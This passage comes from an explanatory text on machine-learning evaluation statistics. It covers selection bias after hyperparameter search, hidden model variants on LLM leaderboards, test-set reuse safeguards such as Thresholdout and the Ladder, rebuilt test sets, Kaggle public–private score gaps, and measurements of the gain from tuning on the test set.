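The 95% guarantee is an average over all the configurations that might win. A poor configuration might win one search in a thousand because of a very lucky score. The interval would then nearly always miss that configuration's true error, but this would hardly change the average. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives intervals that are valid given the particular winner. The method chooses the winner partly at random, with better scores more likely to win, and uses the known probabilities of that choice to correct the interval.

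In their simulations, these intervals were no longer than the zoom intervals, and an older method with the same conditional guarantee gave intervals almost six times as long in one example. However, the analyst sometimes deploys a configuration that did not have the best score. The theory also requires the scores to be approximately normal, with a covariance the analyst can estimate.

### When the saved predictions are not enough

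The bootstrap correction is a reasonable replacement for nested cross-validation after a grid or random search, if the analyst has kept the predictions of every configuration. It corrects only for the choice among those configurations. If the analyst selected genes using all the samples before cross-validating, every configuration's score is already too optimistic, and resampling the saved predictions does not remove that bias.

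Missing columns are a more common problem. Suppose the analyst tried 100 equally good configurations but saved only the winner's predictions. The winner then wins every resample, so the "corrected" error is still 16.8% on average. Saving the best five raises the estimate to just under 19%, which is still too low. The table should also include failed runs, abandoned ideas and features dropped after a disappointing result, but few analysts record them.

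Adaptive searches cause a similar bias even if the table is complete. Paraschakis and colleagues say that their approximation is valid only when the analyst fixes the configurations beforehand, and that the effect of an adaptive search is unclear. For example, the majority vote on coin-flip labels, with 100 labellings and 1,000 reviews, has a validation error of about 40% and a true error of 50%. If the analyst adds the vote as another column, it wins almost every resample. Its error on the rows left out is also about 40%, because the labels of those rows helped to build it. Nested cross-validation would give an estimate of about 50%, because it repeats the whole search in each outer fold.

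Ordinary searches are much less extreme, but nested cross-validation or a reserved test set is still safer after Bayesian optimisation or manual tuning. Nested cross-validation requires a search that can be automated, so it cannot be used with most manual tuning.

Someone reading a published result usually has only the winning score. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) studies companies that privately test several variants of a language model and submit the best one to a public ranking. Meta, for example, tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release. Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a company tested or how strongly their scores were correlated, so no fixed correction is possible.

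Yang and Chen instead calculate how many hidden variants there could be before a claim is no longer statistically significant. In one of their examples, a company's lead over a rival remains significant with up to 17 hidden variants, provided that the scores of every pair have a correlation of at least 0.56. With 27, the lead is no longer significant. The calculation assumes that the company fixed its variants in advance, so it does not cover variants developed in response to benchmark scores. They also checked 394 claims that a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than the one ranked just below it. For 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically significant even if there had been no hidden variants.

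## Reusing a test set, and replacing it with a fresh one

A reserved test set gives an unbiased error estimate for one frozen model. On a public benchmark, many research groups score their models on the same test set and see each other's results before designing their next models. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt note in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) that researchers had reported hundreds of results on ImageNet's 50,000 test images. Strictly speaking, those images have become a validation set.

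A set that large can be reused many times with little bias. Suppose 1,000 models all have a true error of 24.4%, the average for the 66 ImageNet classifiers that Mania and colleagues compared. The standard error on 50,000 images is 0.19 points, so if the measured errors were independent, the lowest would be about 0.6 points too low. If they had a correlation of 0.6, it would be about 0.4 points too low. Deliberate overfitting could produce a much larger bias. If the 50,000 labels were coin flips, a majority vote built from 1,000 scores would look about 4.5 points more accurate than it is.

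### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets an analyst consult a test set many times. A program keeps the test set, and the analyst can only ask it for a model's error. Before starting, the analyst sets a threshold (say, four percentage points), a noise level and a budget. For each model, the program follows these steps:

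1. Stop if the budget is zero.
2. Compute the model's error on the training set and on the test set.
3. If the two errors differ by less than the threshold, return the training error.
4. If they differ by more, return the test error plus a small random number, and reduce the budget by one.

The program also adds random noise to the threshold itself. With a threshold of four points and a budget of ten, three models might get these replies:

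| Model | Training error | Test error | Reply | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19.0% | 20.5% | 19.0% | 10 |
| B | 12.0% | 20.0% | 20.3% | 9 |
| C | 18.0% | 20.0% | 18.0% | 9 |

The replies for A and C are slightly wrong, and the analyst must accept errors up to about the size of the threshold. In return, those two replies reveal only that the training and test errors are close. The reply for B reveals more, but the noise hides the effect of any single test example.

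The guarantee rests on differential privacy, a standard computer scientists developed to protect personal records. An algorithm meets it if replacing any one example barely changes the probability of any reply. This resembles Seldin's check, which swaps one held-out example for a fresh one. With Thresholdout, the swap would hardly ever change the chosen model, so the model's test error stays close to its generalisation error.

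A flexible model can have a training error of zero, which would use up some of the budget every time the model is checked against the test set. Dwork and colleagues point out that the training error is only a guess, and that the guarantee holds for a guess from any source. An analyst could supply the model's validation error instead, which will usually be much closer to the test error.

### An experiment with 10,000 useless features

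To test the method, Dwork and colleagues generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 features each. The features were random noise and the labels were coin flips, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. They split the examples equally into a training set and a test set.

Their simulated analyst kept a feature if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was at least one standard error from zero in each. Of these, the analyst took the 500 features with the strongest training correlations and predicted the label from their sum, after reversing the sign of those with negative correlations. With an ordinary test set, this classifier was over 63% accurate on both the training and the test data.

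A short calculation explains that figure. A useless feature passes the check by chance about 5% of the time, so about 500 of the 10,000 pass. On the test data, the correlation of a feature that passes averages 1.5 standard errors, or 0.015. Each of these features barely predicts the test labels, but their sum is shifted towards the right label by about a third of its standard deviation, so it gives the right answer 63% of the time. The test set overestimated accuracy even though the analyst used it only to confirm patterns already found in the training data.

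The researchers then repeated the experiment using Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04. The training and test correlations of a useless feature rarely differ by that much, so Thresholdout nearly always returned the training correlation. The analyst learned almost nothing about the test set, and the classifier did not overfit to it.

In another version, 20 of the features were weakly related to the label. The analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout, so the protection did not hide the real pattern.

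### The price of the guarantee

These experiments used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires. The theorem covers an analyst who submits $m$ models, of which at most $B$ have training errors far from their true errors. To keep every reply within $\tau$ of the true error with probability $1-\beta$, the test set needs a size of order

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\Big\{B,\ \sqrt{B\ln\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\Big\}.$$

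The number of models appears only inside logarithms, but the expression omits very large constants. With 100 models, a budget of ten, a tolerance of five points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 55 million test examples. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee with a separate fresh test set for each model, using only about 166,000 examples in total. The theorem requires fewer examples only with far more models. For a million models, it requires about 112 million examples, compared with 3.5 billion for separate test sets.

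The budget is another weakness. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) argue in *The Generic Holdout* that an analyst who explores freely will propose many ideas that fail on the test set, and each failure uses up some of the budget. Their alternative reveals only whether a model meets a target, and the analyst stops after the first success or the first few.

This is safe because every reply before the first success is "no". The analyst could in principle have listed in advance which model to try after each "no", so the guarantee for a fixed list applies. For 100 models and 1,000 test reviews, the margin is 6.4 points, compared with 59 points for an analyst who sees every score. The analyst does not learn the successful model's error, so has to measure it on another small test set.

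### The Ladder

Contestants in a machine learning competition mainly need to know whether they have improved. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for this case. The leaderboard shows a team's best score so far. If a new submission's test error is lower than this score by more than a set step, the leaderboard shows the new error, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise the score doesn't change.

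A good step is hard to choose before a competition starts, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates it for each submission. The step is one standard error of the difference in error rate between the new submission and the best earlier one, measured on the same examples. If exactly one of the two models is right on 5% of 1,000 reviews, the step is about 0.7 percentage points. A team whose best error is 20% would still see 20% after submitting a model with an error of 19.6%, but would see 19.1% after submitting one with an error of 19.1%.

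The Ladder limits the information available to the majority-vote attack. Each random labelling that beats the best score so far makes the next one less likely to do so, and only about $\log k$ of $k$ labellings will succeed. In Blum and Hardt's simulation with 4,000 labels, the attack gained no more than the best of $k$ random labellings would. They prove that the leaderboard's error is at most of order $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, however adaptive the contestants are. No method can guarantee an error smaller than order $(\log k/n)^{1/2}$.

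They also recomputed the rankings of a real competition on predicting photo quality, using 1,785 submissions. Only a few neighbouring places in the top ten changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. That competition had little overfitting, so this test shows only that the Ladder does little harm. Thresholdout could run a leaderboard too, but according to Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015), the Ladder is more accurate for that purpose.

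Feldman, Frostig and Hardt wrote in 2019 that benchmarks, competitions and product testing still widely used ordinary test sets. There are several likely reasons. Both methods need someone to keep the test labels secret, and many benchmarks publish theirs. A researcher whose model falls short of the current best gets no score to put in a paper. Contestants can also open extra accounts to get more feedback, and according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

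Perhaps the main reason is that ordinary reuse has turned out to do less harm than the theory allows.

### Rebuilt test sets

In 2014, Dwork and colleagues considered the harm from reusing a test set well established. They cited Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, where comparing reused test sets with single-use ones "frequently reveals significant overfitting". Studies from 2018 and 2019 mostly did not find such overfitting.

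Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and rescored published models on them. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, October 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

Write $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{\text{old}}$ and $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{\text{new}}$ for a model's error on the two test sets, and $\mathrm{err}_{\text{old}}$ and $\mathrm{err}_{\text{new}}$ for its true error on the distributions behind them. The rise in error then has three parts:

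$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{\text{new}} - \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{\text{old}} = \underbrace{\big(\mathrm{err}_{\text{old}} - \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{\text{old}}\big)}_{\text{overfitting to the old set}} + \underbrace{\big(\mathrm{err}_{\text{new}} - \mathrm{err}_{\text{old}}\big)}_{\text{change in the data}} + \underbrace{\big(\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_{\text{new}} - \mathrm{err}_{\text{new}}\big)}_{\text{chance}}.$$

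The first part contains the optimistic bias, the second has nothing to do with reuse, and the last averages to zero if nobody used the new set to choose the models.

The ranking of the models suggests that the change in the data caused most of the fall. If reuse had caused it, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because their designers had seen the most test results. Mania and colleagues, two of whom worked on the rebuilt test sets, report that newer models with better scores on the old set also did better on the new one. The old and new accuracies lay close to a straight line.

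Data from Fregonara and colleagues support this. They trained eight types of image classifier on CIFAR-10, tuned them on validation images, and scored them on other images from the same pool. Accuracy ranged from 92.3% to 95.4%. On 2,000 images from the rebuilt test set, the same models were 6.6 to 8.5 points less accurate. Tuning bias cannot explain the fall, because nobody had tuned these models on the images used for the first scores. The designers of the eight classifiers may have looked at scores on the original test set, but its images made up only a sixth of the pool.

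### 120 Kaggle competitions

Rebuilding a test set always risks changing the distribution. Kaggle avoids this by splitting each test set into two parts, normally at random. Contestants see their score on the public part throughout the competition and their score on the private part only at the end. The difference between the two scores estimates how much a submission has overfitted to the public part.

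Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). In the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, which had between 5,859 and 35,247 submissions, public and private accuracies were almost equal. Among the top 10% of submissions, they differed by about one percentage point in two of the four competitions, and in one of those two the private accuracy was higher.

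The researchers also calculated the average difference between public and private accuracy for 34 competitions. It was mostly between −2 and +2 percentage points, and was positive about as often as negative. Of the five competitions with larger gaps, one had not been split at random and the others had very little test data, such as 90 public examples or recordings from seven people. The researchers suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

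A more sensitive statistical test found more large gaps than chance would produce in most of the four largest competitions, especially among the best submissions. But with test sets this large, even a tiny difference is statistically significant.

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on test set reuse make results more reliable. Their data are not enough to answer this, because Kaggle hides the test labels and limits how often contestants can submit. Without those protections, the gaps they measured might have been larger.

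### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation is that models tend to make the same mistakes, so the best-scoring model is less likely to have won by luck. Mania and colleagues ran a random search over the hyperparameters of a CIFAR-10 network and compared 1,235 saved models, which agreed far more often than expected from their accuracies alone. They also considered a simplified case in which every model is right on a shared set of easy images and errs independently on the rest. In that case, researchers could test about 100 million models on ImageNet's 50,000 images and still know every accuracy to within one percentage point. Real models do not err independently on the hard images, and Mania and colleagues expect this dependence to allow even more tests.

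Having many classes probably also reduces overfitting to a reused test set, as Feldman, Frostig and Hardt argue. With two classes, an analyst can reverse a labelling that does worse than chance to get one that does better. This doesn't work with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, because knowing that a label is wrong leaves 999 other possibilities.

How analysts use the test set may matter too. Blum and Hardt observe that an analyst who uses it only to check whether a new model scores well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder algorithm.

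### 36,000 models tuned on the test set

Researchers also reuse public benchmarks more directly. The official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a programming library, keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the same images used to calculate the reported accuracy. BERT's developers chose the language model's hyperparameters on the development sets of GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and researchers commonly report results on those same sets. Fregonara and colleagues measured how much this practice inflates accuracy.

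They used five benchmarks and eight models for each. MNIST-1D consists of simple signals based on handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs. The other three are GLUE tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). One run for one model worked as follows:

1. Draw a new random split into training, validation and test sets, with the validation and test sets the same size.
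2. Draw 30 random configurations and train a model with each.
3. Choose the configuration with the highest validation accuracy, and separately the one with the highest test accuracy.
4. Subtract the test accuracy of the validation choice from that of the test choice.

With 30 runs for each of the eight models, this took 7,200 trained models per benchmark and 36,000 in total.

The difference in step 4 is the gain from tuning on the test set. It is never negative, and it was exactly zero in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, nearly always because both choices were the same configuration. The validation and test sets have the same size and distribution, so the two choices are equally good on average. However, the test score is unbiased for the configuration chosen on the validation set and inflated for the one chosen on the test set. The average difference over many runs therefore equals the optimistic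 bias of tuning on the test set.

| Benchmark | Test examples per run | Average gain, lowest to highest of the eight models | Models that overtook another when only they were test-tuned | Models that overtook another when all were test-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.7 to 1.6 points | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.1 to 0.2 points | 1 | 0 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.3 to 2.8 points | 5 | 0 |
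| MRPC | 750 | 1.0 to 1.6 points | 5 | 1 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.2 to 0.9 points | 4 | 1 |

The size of the test set explains much of the difference between benchmarks. For 30 equally good configurations with independent errors, the order-statistics formula predicts a bias of about 4 points on RTE and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The actual gains were smaller, as expected when configurations differ in quality and make similar mistakes.

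When only one model was tuned on the test set, it overtook a rival in 18 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. When all eight were tuned on the test set, the ranking changed only twice, both times between neighbours less than 0.4 points apart, and the best model never changed. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that it is unfair to compare test-tuned models with validation-tuned ones, but reasonable to compare test-tuned models with one another.

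Those rankings are averages over 30 runs, but a published benchmark usually has a single test set. Within a single run, tuning all eight models on the test set changed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 model pairs, depending on the benchmark. Drawing a new split changed more of them, 2.5 to 7.2, even when the researchers tuned only on validation data.

They describe the gain as small because it was less than the run-to-run standard deviation of accuracy in 35 of the 40 combinations. This comparison makes the bias look less harmful than it is. Run-to-run noise lowers scores as often as it raises them, so averaging over repeated runs reduces it, but averaging does not remove the bias, which always raises the score.

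The search was also mild. Trying more random configurations would probably not change the results much, since going from 30 equally good configurations to 1,000 raises the expected bias by only about 60%. The researchers acknowledge that adaptive methods such as Bayesian optimisation or manual tuning could produce larger gaps. They did not test regression problems, and they gave all eight models the same number of trials, whereas on a real benchmark one laboratory may try thousands of configurations and another only ten.

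### When the bias differs between methods

Cawley and Talbot found that a biased protocol could favour one classifier even when they applied it to every classifier, because some methods overfit more during tuning. The new results are compatible with this. On RTE, test-tuning added 1.3 points to the most accurate model, RoBERTa, and 2.8 points to the least accurate, DistilBERT. The bias therefore favoured DistilBERT by 1.5 points, but RoBERTa still led by 13.0 points, down from 14.6 before test-tuning.

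Cawley and Talbot's three classifiers were almost equally good, so a difference of a few tenths of a point was enough to change their order. Evaluating models with the same biased protocol preserves their ranking only if the gaps between the models are larger than the differences between their biases. Many new methods beat the previous best by less than a point, and biases can easily differ by that much when test sets are small.

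### What a fresh test set achieves

The examples in a fresh test set played no part in building the existing models. The set therefore gives an unbiased estimate of each model's error on the distribution the new examples came from, no matter how often people used the old set.

Fregonara and colleagues demonstrated this with the 2,000 rebuilt CIFAR-10 images. Test-tuning had added an average of about 0.12 points on the original pool, but the gain disappeared on the rebuilt set, where the test-tuned configurations averaged 86.12% accuracy and the validation-tuned ones 86.16%. When the researchers then chose the configuration with the highest accuracy on the rebuilt images, the average rose to 86.55%. Some of that improvement may be real, since the new images are different, but reporting it would again mean choosing and scoring on the same data.

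Fresh data is expensive because people have to collect and label it. Measuring an error of 20% to within one point takes about 6,100 new reviews. Measuring how much the old test set understates a model's error takes more, because the estimates from both sets are uncertain. Estimating the difference to within one point takes about 12,300 reviews in each set. Comparing an old model with a new one also requires rescoring the old one on the fresh data, which is impossible if its owner has withdrawn it.

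### Separating overfitting from a change in the data

Suppose a review classifier has an error of 18% on the old test set and 23% on a fresh one. The five extra points could come from overfitting to the old set or from harder new reviews. A comparison model can help separate the two if the analyst fixed it before looking at any test results. If its error rises from 22% to 26%, the new reviews seem to be about four points harder, which leaves about one point for overfitting.

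This reasoning assumes that the change in the data affects both models equally. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images, the most accurate of Fregonara and colleagues' eight models lost 6.6 points of accuracy and the least accurate lost 8.5, although neither was tuned on test data. With several comparison models of different accuracy, the analyst can fit a line relating old and new errors and check whether the heavily tuned model has a higher new error than the line predicts.

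A simpler method is to collect one large batch of examples, shuffle it and hold part of it back, as Kaggle does for its private scores. Both parts then come from the same distribution, so any difference between a model's scores on them, beyond chance, is due to reuse of the other part. The analyst must pay for the held-back labels long before using them, and can't use them to detect later changes in the data.

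### When to replace a test set

An analyst can decide when to replace a test set by comparing the likely bias with the improvements they want to detect. For $K$ equally good models, the bias is $d_K\sqrt{q/(2n)}$, where $q$ is the share of examples on which exactly one of two models is right. With 20 models, 1,000 test reviews and $q$ of 5%, the bias is about 0.9 points. A team hoping for improvements of half a point would then need a new or larger test set. With 50,000 test reviews, the bias would be only 0.13 points, and the team could keep using the same set for much longer. Adaptive choices can make the bias larger than the formula predicts, so it is better to replace the set early.

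There are other reasons to replace even a rarely used test set. The data may have changed since the test set was collected, or copies of the test examples may have got into the training data. Such copies are a particular problem for language models, which train on large amounts of text from the internet.

### Private and renewed questions

Benchmark organisers can also keep the test set private. ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles released in 2025, has three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. One is public. The organisers use another to score commercial models, which run on their owners' computers, so the organisers have to send them the tasks. They reserve the third for a competition whose entries run without internet access. The previous version of the benchmark used the same 100 hidden tasks in several competitions since 2020, and each reported score revealed a little about them.

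With 120 tasks and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so a small lead on such a benchmark is weak evidence that one model is better. Keeping test labels secret can also lead researchers to test on other data. GLUE withholds the labels of its official test sets, and Fregonara and colleagues describe how researchers came to use the development sets as test sets instead, often tuning on them too.

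Some benchmark developers renew their questions by asking people to write new ones that the best current models get wrong. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that the institute's researchers proved that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds. Questions chosen because a model fails on them are also not a random sample of what the model will face in use, so the error on them does not estimate its generalisation error, even on the first attempt.
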